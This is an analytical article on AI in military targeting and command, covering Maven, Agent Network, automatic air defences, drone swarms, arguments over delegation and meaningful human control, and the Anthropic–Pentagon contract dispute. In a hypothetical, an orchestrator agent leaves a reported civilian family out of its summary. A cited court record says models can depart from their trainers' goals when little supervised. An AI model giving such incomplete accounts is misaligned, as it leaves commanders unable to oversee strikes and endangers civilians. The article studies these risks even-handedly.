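On 1 October 2026 the Marine Corps also opened Maven Smart System accounts to authorised personnel in units at every level (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Army is building its own system, Next Generation Command and Control, around a shared layer of data. In a May 2026 exercise the system linked sensors, artillery and airspace management across Hawaii, the US mainland and the Philippines (U.S. Army, 2026, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*). The Army's announcement is mostly about connecting systems and is not evidence that the software now chooses targets or weapons. In October the Army gave the defence company Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to extend the system to more units (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

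### Agent Network

Maven's users still do much of the searching themselves, through maps, lists and menus. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched on 25 June 2026, is meant to search without a user's request. In the launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the Pentagon says agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds".

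The Pentagon's digital and AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The project's first uses are military decision-making and what officials call predictive targeting, according to Perez, a reporter for the technology outlet MeriTalk. The longer-term aim is a common network of agents, so that units don't each have to build their own tools.

According to the announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders remain in charge of every decision. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) published in January gives the project a wider scope, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. Both statements can be true if agents work on every step while a commander makes the decisions. But the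 announcement doesn't exclude agents nominating targets, and an agent that offers a commander targeting options is probably doing that.

Palantir and a start-up called Lumbra supply the underlying technology. Wheatley (2026), in *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI*, describes the three parts of Lumbra's platform:

- **Nebula** manages the agents and traces each claim they make back to the original data, so that an expert can check it.
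- **StarChart** links information from different datasets and labels it by sensitivity.
- **Astrolabe** enforces rules on the agents, measures their performance before deployment and monitors them afterwards.

Nebula could help an officer find doubts missing from a summary, but the officer would need time and a reason to look. The description comes from the company itself and includes no error rates.

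There is no clear public report of a command using Agent Network in operations. The main news since June is that Lumbra raised $25 million in November. The company says its agents were running on a top-secret defence network within six months of an earlier intelligence contract, but that was a separate project.

The Pentagon already has many agents of other kinds. Stanley told Congress in May that its general AI portal had deployed over 60,000, some to answer questions about the law of armed conflict. The Army has planned a cyber-defence team made up entirely of agents in roles such as network analyst, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports that a Pentagon intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme admitted that tracking how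 every agent performs is a major challenge.

### Air defences that can fire automatically

Armed forces have delegated more to air and missile defence systems than to Maven, and did so decades earlier. Examples are Patriot's automatic mode and the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for a ship's last defence against missiles. Phalanx can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets without a separate human decision for each one.

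Navies and armies accept automatic fire against incoming missiles partly because a crew may have only seconds to respond, and partly because such missiles are fairly easy to tell apart from most other things in the sky. That description fits a fast object heading for a runway, but not a slow one over a town. People make their main decisions beforehand, when they switch on automatic mode and set what the system may fire at.

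### Drones that finish an attack without their link

In Ukraine, both sides use small attack drones that a pilot steers by live video. Jamming or low terrain often breaks the connection just before impact. With terminal-guidance software, the pilot selects a target on the screen, the software locks on to its image, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way even if the link fails.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The estimate comes from a war in which both sides keep changing their jammers and drones, so the figures could change.

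The drone's pilot still finds the target and decides to attack it, and software takes over only the final approach. But once the drone loses its link to the pilot, nobody can call off the attack, and the drone will continue even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target in the last seconds.

A drone that looks for its own target has taken over much more of the decision. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a NATO-backed Swedish drone picked a target and bombed it, though it relied on a map that a person had drawn. Such a map can be part of a mission envelope because it limits where the drone may act, but it doesn't help the drone tell a military lorry from a civilian one inside the boundary.

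### Swarms

In a swarm, several drones coordinate over a shared network, so one person can direct more of them than a pilot could steer by hand. On 8 January 2026, US troops at Camp Blanding in Florida sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks. A lead drone guided the other three to their targets. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) quotes a defence official as saying that a single operator commanded three types of drone. The official did not say whether or how the drones used AI.

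Auterion (2026), whose software the drones appear to have used, calls them autonomous and describes the test as a global first. The test showed that one person can direct several armed drones in a coordinated attack, but it is not evidence that the software chose the targets.

The test was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon programme that later required much more. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026), competitors had to fly at least four drones at once and complete whole missions, such as finding and attacking a target. The Pentagon wanted agents that assign roles to the drones without a central controller whose loss would stop the swarm. Operators should rarely have to intervene, but the swarm should stay under "meaningful human command". It is unclear whether this means that a person approves each strike or only the mission.

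The Pentagon also asked for drones that can adjust their confidence thresholds during a mission. A threshold is the minimum confidence the software needs to label an object as, for instance, a tank. If the software lowered the threshold in flight, the swarm might attack objects that would not have met the threshold the commander approved.

Stanley calls Swarm Forge "semi-autonomous". Lockheed Martin says it successfully demonstrated offensive and defensive swarm software at the programme's trial in June, but this is a maker's claim without published figures. In a separate DARPA test, four robot ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

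The prize challenge for giving plain-language orders to vehicle fleets has grown into a programme called Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The Pentagon announced in November that the programme lets one operator direct different kinds of unmanned vehicle together (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). A new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to bring the US military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters and begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

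### Chinese command agents

Far less is reliably known about China. In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at a college of the Chinese military's National Defence University had built an "AI commander" that ran whole campaigns in computer war games. The researchers confined it to the laboratory.

Reuters reported in 2025 on a system from Xi'an Technological University that uses a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers said that it assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and estimated that human planners would need 48 hours. Their figures don't measure the quality of the assessments. Both reports show that Chinese researchers are working on agents for command, but not that any Chinese unit relies on one in the field.

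### Who or what performs each function

The table divides each attack into five functions. For Agent Network and Swarm Forge, it lists what officials have announced or requested, because there is little public evidence of how either works in practice.

| System | Detects | Nominates | Chooses the weapon | Approves | Carries out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Software, with analysts checking | Software and analysts | Software ranks options and a person picks | A person | Military units |
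| Agent Network | Agents | Agents offer options to commanders | Not stated publicly | A commander | Military units |
| Patriot, semi-automatic mode | Radar and software | Software | Software | An operator | Software launches and guides the interceptor |
| Patriot, automatic mode | Radar and software | Software | Software | Nobody, though an operator can stop it | Software launches and guides the interceptor |
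| Phalanx, automatic mode | Radar and software | Software | Fixed, since it has one gun | Nobody, though the crew can stop it | Software aims and fires |
| Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance | A pilot, from video | A pilot or commander | People, before launch | A pilot | Software steers the final approach |
| Swarm Forge requirements | Software on the drones | Software | Agents assign roles to drones | Unclear | Drones |
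| Chinese "AI commander" | Simulation only | Software | Software | Software | Simulated forces |

Detection is the most widely automated function. Software now also nominates targets in most of these systems and ranks or chooses weapons in several. Armed forces keep a person at the approval step more often than at any other, and among the systems in service the clear exceptions are air defences in automatic mode.

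People who approve attacks can have very different jobs. A Ukrainian drone pilot finds the target on video, judges what it is and hands over only the last seconds of flight to software. A Maven user may receive a target that software has already detected, ranked and matched with an aircraft. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, but the Maven user, unlike the pilot, may not have watched the target and may know only what the system displays.

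## The case for giving machines more of the decision

Supporters of delegation see the approval step as the point where a force can least afford to wait. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some attacks leave a defender only seconds or minutes to respond.
2. Even when each decision allows longer, an enemy can force more decisions than a staff can handle.
3. An enemy can jam or cut the links to the people whose approval a system needs.
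4. Rivals will let machines decide, whatever one's own side does.
5. A force that waits for a person's approval will therefore act too late, or not at all, and lose.

The case for giving machines more of the decision rests on the speed of combat, the numbers involved, broken communications links and competition with rivals. An essay in Small Wars Journal puts it most starkly, arguing that unless military systems can defend themselves without human authorisation, a country may lose the first decisive battles before its president can make a decision. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* adds that American military staffs still follow a 200-year-old Napoleonic model, and that China plans to disrupt US decision networks with cyber, electronic and long-range attacks.

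The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that the machine decides well enough to make the time saved worthwhile. For example, if the slow object over the town is a light aircraft, shooting at it quickly is worse than not shooting at all.

### Who holds the view, and how much they would delegate

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 comes closest to an official statement of this case. In it, the Department of War calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and tells its leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI behaviour that doesn't fully match what people intend. The department wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, and the department lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers".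 Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a January 2026 speech that such barriers now count as operational risks.

Nearly all of this concerns how fast the Pentagon adopts software, not how fast it fires weapons. The unclassified text contains no rule on who must approve an attack, and an officer could agree with all of it and still want a person to approve each strike. Hegseth told senators in April that "humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions", the Washington Examiner reported. But the two speeds are connected, because a crew whose software changes every few weeks has less time to learn where it goes wrong.

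Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has extended the argument to the decision to fire. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes a podcast interview in which he imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones by itself while soldiers sleep. He wants the degree of autonomy to depend on the risk. By his account, Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but he refused to negotiate exceptions case by case because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. The company disputes parts of this account and argues that even the best current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Both sides accept that some uses are safer than others, but they disagree about whether a supplier may set the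 limits.

In May, Michael told a Senate subcommittee that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The Pentagon was then asking for $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group, up from $225 million the year before.

Patrick Biltgen of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, speaking about the planned American missile shield Golden Dome, said that "the human is the weak point in the loop" and that some scenarios may need a "full auto mode" (SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025)). Developers of autonomous drones more often base their case on jamming, which is why terminal guidance exists.

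The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is part of the same movement, though its purpose is narrower than its name suggests. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he argued Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt, rather than the superiority of one type of drone. The command would therefore both buy drones and fight with them, so that operators and engineers can change designs quickly. Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The approved mission, which Vincent quotes from a November memo, is about building cheap unmanned systems in quantity and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than one's own side does. None of this determines who approves an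 attack. The planners wrote in an open letter that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", but they measure success by how fast a usable solution reaches the battlefield (*Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

### How much time different decisions allow

The argument from tempo is strongest in missile defence. The crew of the destroyer USS Carney had "mere seconds" to respond to Houthi ballistic missiles fired from Yemen, Task & Purpose reported. Another Houthi missile came within a nautical mile of the USS Gravely, according to Military Times (2024). People still took part in these decisions. The Carney's captain said he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers and watch teams as well as in the ship's systems.

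Those crews faced a few weapons at a time. The Carney shot down a ballistic missile and three drones in one night, and an expert told Military Times that nobody yet knew how well crews would handle more complex salvos. If twelve objects approach the airfield within two minutes, the officer has ten seconds for each. Approving each shot individually would be a formality at that pace, and I doubt anyone would defend it as oversight.

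But even when there are only seconds to fire, somebody chooses hours earlier whether to switch on automatic mode, which part of the sky it covers and whether to close the airspace to civilian aircraft. The speed of an attack is no reason to give those choices to a machine. Michael's figure of 90 seconds comes from a plan to hit the missile soon after launch, before it releases decoys. He considers autonomy low-risk there "because it's in space", but a rocket carrying a satellite also climbs fast from a launch site, and destroying one by mistake could start the war that the shield is meant to prevent.

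Jamming justifies autonomy only for the last stretch of a drone's flight. Bondar estimates that autonomous navigation gets several times as many drones to their targets, which is a strong reason to let software finish an attack that a pilot has chosen, but a much weaker reason to let software select the target. If the link fails before the pilot has picked a target, the drone can turn back or land, and the usual loss is one drone and one missed opportunity.

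A missile launcher that fires and then drives away might stay in place for ten minutes. If analysts need eight minutes to find and identify it, the officer has two minutes to decide whether to attack. If software does the same work in one minute, the officer has nine. In this case, automating the early steps gives the officer more time to decide, unless the commander uses the extra time to attack sooner or to attack more targets.

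Planners can spend days checking a fixed building on a prepared target list, so any hurry comes from the commander's own timetable. Supporters can fairly reply that a timetable has military value, because hitting many air-defence sites at once protects aircrews and stops the enemy from moving what it can. That justifies carrying out the strikes quickly, but planners can still check the targets before the first aircraft takes off. If a building's use may have changed since it was listed, they can check it again in minutes or hours.

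Staff work is even slower. A Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that generative AI had helped the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps write a set of operations orders in about six weeks instead of the usual nine to twelve months. Even on that shorter schedule, people have ample time to read the orders.

### What rivals might do

President Trump wrote in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons and requires a review every year after that.

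The memorandum offers no evidence for the charge, and there is little public information on China. The Chinese "AI commander" ran only in laboratory war games. The *Washington Examiner* cites a *New York Times* report that autonomous drones in a Chinese parade alarmed the Pentagon, which judged that it was behind. But Michael told senators that the United States led in AI by six to twelve months. Both may be right, since a country can lead in AI models and lag in drones. Neither claim shows when a Chinese commander would let software approve an attack.

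Supporters reply that weapons take years to develop, so a country that waits for proof will be too late. This is a good reason to build and test such systems, but not to be the first to switch them on. The essay in Small Wars Journal argues only for keeping them ready in case an enemy starts the fighting.

The premise also depends on delegation helping the side that does it. In 2003, a Patriot system in automatic mode shot down an American F-18, and its speed did not help the United States. A rival whose software often made such mistakes would be weaker despite acting faster. Each side may also treat the other's preparations as proof of its intentions, which would leave both with systems that neither wanted to use.

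### Arkin's humanitarian argument

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, also sees people as the weak point, but because of their behavior rather than their speed. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) argues that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain. It has no fear or anger, and it could combine data from more sensors than a person can. It could also record and report violations by its own side.

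Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe. He cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The airfield officer could make the same mistake after deciding too early that the slow object is a drone.

His evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, for instance by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Some 17% agreed that all non-combatants should count as insurgents. Just over half of the soldiers (55%) and only 40% of the marines said they would turn in a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

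The argument requires only that a robot break the law less often than the soldiers it replaces. Fewer civilians would then die, and Arkin thinks there might be a moral duty to use the robot. This is a serious challenge to anyone who defends human decisions without asking how good those decisions are.

Arkin sets strict limits on it, however. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he expects success "not soon and not easily", supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and holds that a human must always bear responsibility. Robots would still have to be able to tell fighters from civilians and recognise people who are wounded or surrendering. Arkin would confine them to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone, and to high-intensity war between states. But the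 survey, his best evidence of human failure, describes troops fighting an insurgency, a kind of war he says such robots are not yet meant for.

The benefit of removing emotion also varies with the job. An infantryman who has just lost a friend may well be angry and frightened. An officer approving targets from a distant headquarters is in less danger, so removing fear would change less. Some of the causes of atrocity Arkin lists, such as pressure for a high body count, come from superiors. A robot without anger would not resist that pressure unless its designers had given it a way to refuse, and Arkin acknowledges that armed forces may be reluctant to allow one.

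### Mistakes at machine speed

Faster decisions can also mean faster mistakes. *Hands on the Trigger*, from the advocacy group ARI (2026), warns that supervision becomes rubber-stamping because machines act faster than people can think. An enemy can also exploit a force's reliance on autonomy by feeding its systems false data. Supporters cite jamming as a reason to delegate decisions to machines, but jamming is only one of the attacks those machines have to withstand.

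Escalation is harder to judge because the clearest cases are hypothetical. Suppose a drone strays across a border and an automated air-defense battery shoots it down. Software on the other side classifies the shot as an attack and fires at the battery. The two countries could be fighting within a minute, even though both systems had followed their instructions. Commanders can reduce the danger by setting escalation thresholds beforehand, but each side controls only its own thresholds, and neither can test how the two sets will interact.

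Copies of one program can also fail together. Suppose an unfamiliar aircraft flies past 100 air-defence posts, and each officer independently has a 2% chance of mistaking it for a missile. On average, two will get it wrong. If the posts all run the same software instead, and there is a 2% chance that it contains a flaw that this aircraft triggers, the average is still two errors, but usually no post will make the mistake, and one time in fifty all 100 will.

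### Commanding agents as subordinates

Some officers would address these dangers through better command. Cody Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, runs dozens of agents at home as a hobby and thinks the military should treat such agents as subordinates. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, draws on mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to decide how. A unit that loses contact can then carry on within its commander's intent. He wants agents to work the same way and run on models the unit controls, so that neither jamming nor a dispute with a supplier can stop them.

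The analogy with mission command is helpful up to a point. The US Army's definition, as War on the Rocks summarises it, relies on competence, mutual trust and shared understanding. Competence is already a problem. Nichols reports that one Anthropic model solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. A commander who has seen a lieutenant handle a difficult job can reasonably trust them with an easy one, but the same inference fails for this model. Nichols proposes certifying agents task by task, which works only for tasks that someone has thought to test.

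AI may also weaken mission command among people. Air University's *Mission Command*, a guide to published work on the subject, warns that senior commanders who see the same information as their forward units may start making those units' decisions.

Another objection is that an agent cannot be punished. A commander can question, retrain, relieve or prosecute a lieutenant who fires on the wrong aircraft. Nichols concedes that an agent has "no career to end" and no guilty mind in law. He replies that the commander must take responsibility for the whole risk, set the conditions for aborting a mission in advance, and keep records of the model version, the orders and every human intervention. He also accepts that copies of an agent can fail together, but argues that finding a flaw in one allows engineers to correct them all. This is a real advantage over retraining a thousand soldiers, provided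 that someone finds the flaw before it causes a failure in combat.

*Synthesized Command & Control*, an article from the National Defense University, goes further by proposing to build the commander's intent and limits into the software, where they would apply continuously, instead of relying on occasional human intervention. Nichols would give a few officers each a unit of agents for a year, with a human staff of ten that includes a lawyer and a technical certifying officer. The agents would begin with intelligence and cyber operations. He is more cautious about physical weapons and would stop short of letting the agents use them.

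## The case for a person deciding every use of force

Many lawyers, campaigners and religious thinkers are more cautious than Nichols and want a person to decide every use of force. Some cite the law of armed conflict, others what attackers owe the people they may kill, and others the unreliability of present AI. All three arguments currently support a human decision, but better software would weaken some more than others.

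### Law, dignity and reliability

The legal argument is that the rules on attacks require judgements about changing circumstances. Additional Protocol I addresses its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people. Proportionality depends on expected civilian harm and military advantage, and either can change within minutes. A commander might judge that destroying a bridge before an enemy column reaches it justifies the risk to three people in a nearby house. Once the column has crossed, destroying the bridge achieves much less, but the three people are still at risk. Software that kept using the estimate of military advantage entered that morning would continue to recommend the strike.

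Somebody therefore has to keep the judgement up to date, but that doesn't mean a person must approve each shot. The Protocol mentions planning an attack as well as deciding on one. When they ratified it, Britain, Germany and other states declared that they would assess the advantage of an attack as a whole. A commander who sends a swarm against an armoured column could call the entire mission one attack and judge it once. That is plausible if the mission lasts ten minutes over an empty plain, but much less so if a drone spends two days looking for military lorries in a populated district.

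The moral argument would apply even to software that never broke the law. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made this argument to the Human Rights Council in 2013. He accepted that robots would not kill from panic or revenge and might save lives on average, but asked whether it could still be wrong to let them decide whom to kill. He argued that a human must make that decision and take moral responsibility for each death, and he called for a moratorium while states worked out rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly holds that the way people reach a decision to kill matters as well as the result.

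Critics reply that war has always killed people whom nobody considered individually, since an artillery crew rarely knows who is under its shells. But whoever ordered the shelling could have thought about who might be there and decided against it. Arkin's argument that machines could kill fewer civilians is harder to answer. If human decisions led to six civilian deaths in a campaign and an unsupervised machine would have caused four, someone who defends human decisions on grounds of dignity has to accept two more deaths for the sake of a better process. Some would accept that, just as they would reject a court that sentenced people by an unexplained formula, even if the formula made fewer errors. Their position is easier to defend for the enemy soldier under attack than for a bystander, who gains little from having been considered.

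The dignity argument barely applies to shooting down an unmanned missile, because nobody is aboard. It does apply to the slow object over the town, which may have a pilot. It also requires the airfield officer to weigh the pilot's life before approving the shot, and an officer who only glances at a label has not done that any more than a machine would.

The practical argument is that current models make too many mistakes, or mistakes that are too hard to predict. Anthropic made this case to the Pentagon in the winter of 2025–26. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The court also lists as undisputed that language models can depart from their trainers'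 goals, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Anyone who relies on this argument alone should be ready to say which test results would change their mind.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the Protocol's rule that states must review new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in an April 2013 paper on UK policy. The group wanted such control over each attack. It later said that a person who simply presses "fire" whenever a computer signals does not have meaningful control. In its view, the person needs accurate information about the target and surroundings, technology that behaves predictably, and enough time to step in.

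The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, and arrived at two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
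- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Suppose a commander tells an organisation of agents to find the launchers that keep hitting the airfield and to avoid harming civilians. One agent searches drone video, another studies radio signals, and another estimates who lives near each suspected site. The orchestrator combines their reports and proposes bombing a covered lorry in a farmyard.

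An engineer can test for tracking by changing a relevant fact and seeing whether the proposal changes. If a family moves back into the farmhouse, the orchestrator should withdraw the strike, delay it or at least warn the officer. It will do none of these if its score contains only target values and hit probabilities, as in the basic weapon-target assignment formula. It may also fail if one agent reports the family but the orchestrator omits this from its summary. An "approve" button solves neither problem, because the officer still doesn't know about the family.

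Tracing can fail in the same strike even though several capable people are involved. The officer knows the law but doesn't know that the orchestrator tends to leave doubts out of its summary. An engineer at the supplier knows about that tendency but not about the farmyard. The commander wrote the order without realising that a priority setting would put this lorry at the top of the list. To satisfy the tracing condition, the armed force could teach the officer about the system's known errors, display what the summary omits, and make clear that the officer is accountable for the approval.

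Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A ship's gun in automatic mode might satisfy both if it fires only at objects moving like missiles, over water that the captain has checked for aircraft, while the farmyard strike could fail both even with an officer's approval. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven made the idea more precise, but people who would rather set limits before the fighting than approve individual attacks can also use their version.

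### Approving each attack or banning some weapons

Some supporters of human control want a person to approve each attack, whatever the weapon. Others want a treaty that bans certain autonomous weapons and restricts the rest.

In 2021 the Red Cross recommended a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and tanks. The treaty would also limit where, for how long and on what scale forces use these weapons, keep them away from civilians, and require a person to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

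Under these rules, a navy could probably keep Phalanx in automatic mode against incoming missiles, which would be forbidden if a person had to approve each attack. But if an officer approves a strike on a person Maven has nominated as a target, the strike satisfies the approval rule, and the proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would not cover it because a person ordered it.

The Red Cross has made separate recommendations for decision-support systems, including in a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General on military AI. It accepts that such software could help commanders avoid harming civilians, and does not seek a general ban. But it wants people to make the legal judgements themselves, with software only supporting their reasoning. It says users should be able to question a recommendation and compare it with other information. The Red Cross also calls for testing, for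 training that covers automation bias, and for limits on the tasks and situations in which forces use the software. It wants commanders to slow the process where possible to leave time for judgement. In the farmyard case, the officer might use that time to look at the original video and see the family.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "any lawful use"

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a contract dispute over who may set such limits. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

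On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. He then formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws.

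The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations its product could support. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later said that at a December meeting, the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The Pentagon did not argue that weapons should operate without people. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the Pentagon does not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

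Michael also doubted whether the software would keep working because, he said, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a critical supplier makes operations uncertain if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Even someone who wants strict human control might prefer elected officials to set the rules, since a company can relax its terms whenever it likes.

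**Anthropic's case.** Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He told Michael that the limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this account, the restriction on autonomous weapons resembles the maximum load a manufacturer prints on a crane. But Anthropic also said that giving up its limits would undermine its founding purpose, and no reliability test could settle that objection. The crane comparison fits surveillance less well, because there the company argued partly that existing law had not anticipated AI.

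The restrictions were weaker in practice than the dispute suggests, because Anthropic was relying on the Pentagon to keep its promise to follow them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, enforce its terms by technical means, or alter or shut down a model it had delivered.

Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation of Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about their contract draft on 4 March, the day after the formal determination, writing, "I think we are very close here."

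The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two to one, under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails, even with good motives. Anthropic could not access a delivered model, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not use old versions indefinitely. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger of an overly restricted model shutting down during an operation. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law targets deliberate subversion and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

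The appeals court accepted that Lin could be right about the narrower law, but it saw the Pentagon's action as a response to a refused contract term, while Lin saw it as retaliation for speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough to direct weapons.

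OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" with some qualifications. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* reproduces the company's red lines, one of which bars anyone from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract clause, as quoted by the blogger drew337494 in *Perfectly Transparent*, is looser. It prohibits OpenAI's system from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control".

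*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes that this wording probably doesn't lock in today's rules. If that's right, the Pentagon could loosen the contractual limit by changing its own policy, and Trump has already ordered it to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company says it will provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software, and keep the models off "edge devices", such as a computer on board a drone. That would make the models hard to use in a drone that has to operate without a link. But a model kept in the cloud could still direct weapons, because an orchestrator can run in a distant data centre and send targets to launchers over a network. OpenAI's safety software would have to detect that use. The arrangement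 also appears to let OpenAI see more of the military's use of its models than Anthropic could, which is odd given the Pentagon's worries about interference by suppliers.

Hegseth's order covers all AI contracts, so the other companies that have agreed to supply classified networks, including Google and SpaceX, have presumably accepted the same clause.

### The UN talks in Geneva

Company contracts do not bind other countries. Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a few states can block the rest. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to work out the elements of an agreement by 2026, but did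 not specify what kind of agreement it would be.

A conference on the results ended early on 21 November 2026, after five days of talks and a night of negotiation. Its chair, Julien Thöni, said that the 128 participating states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

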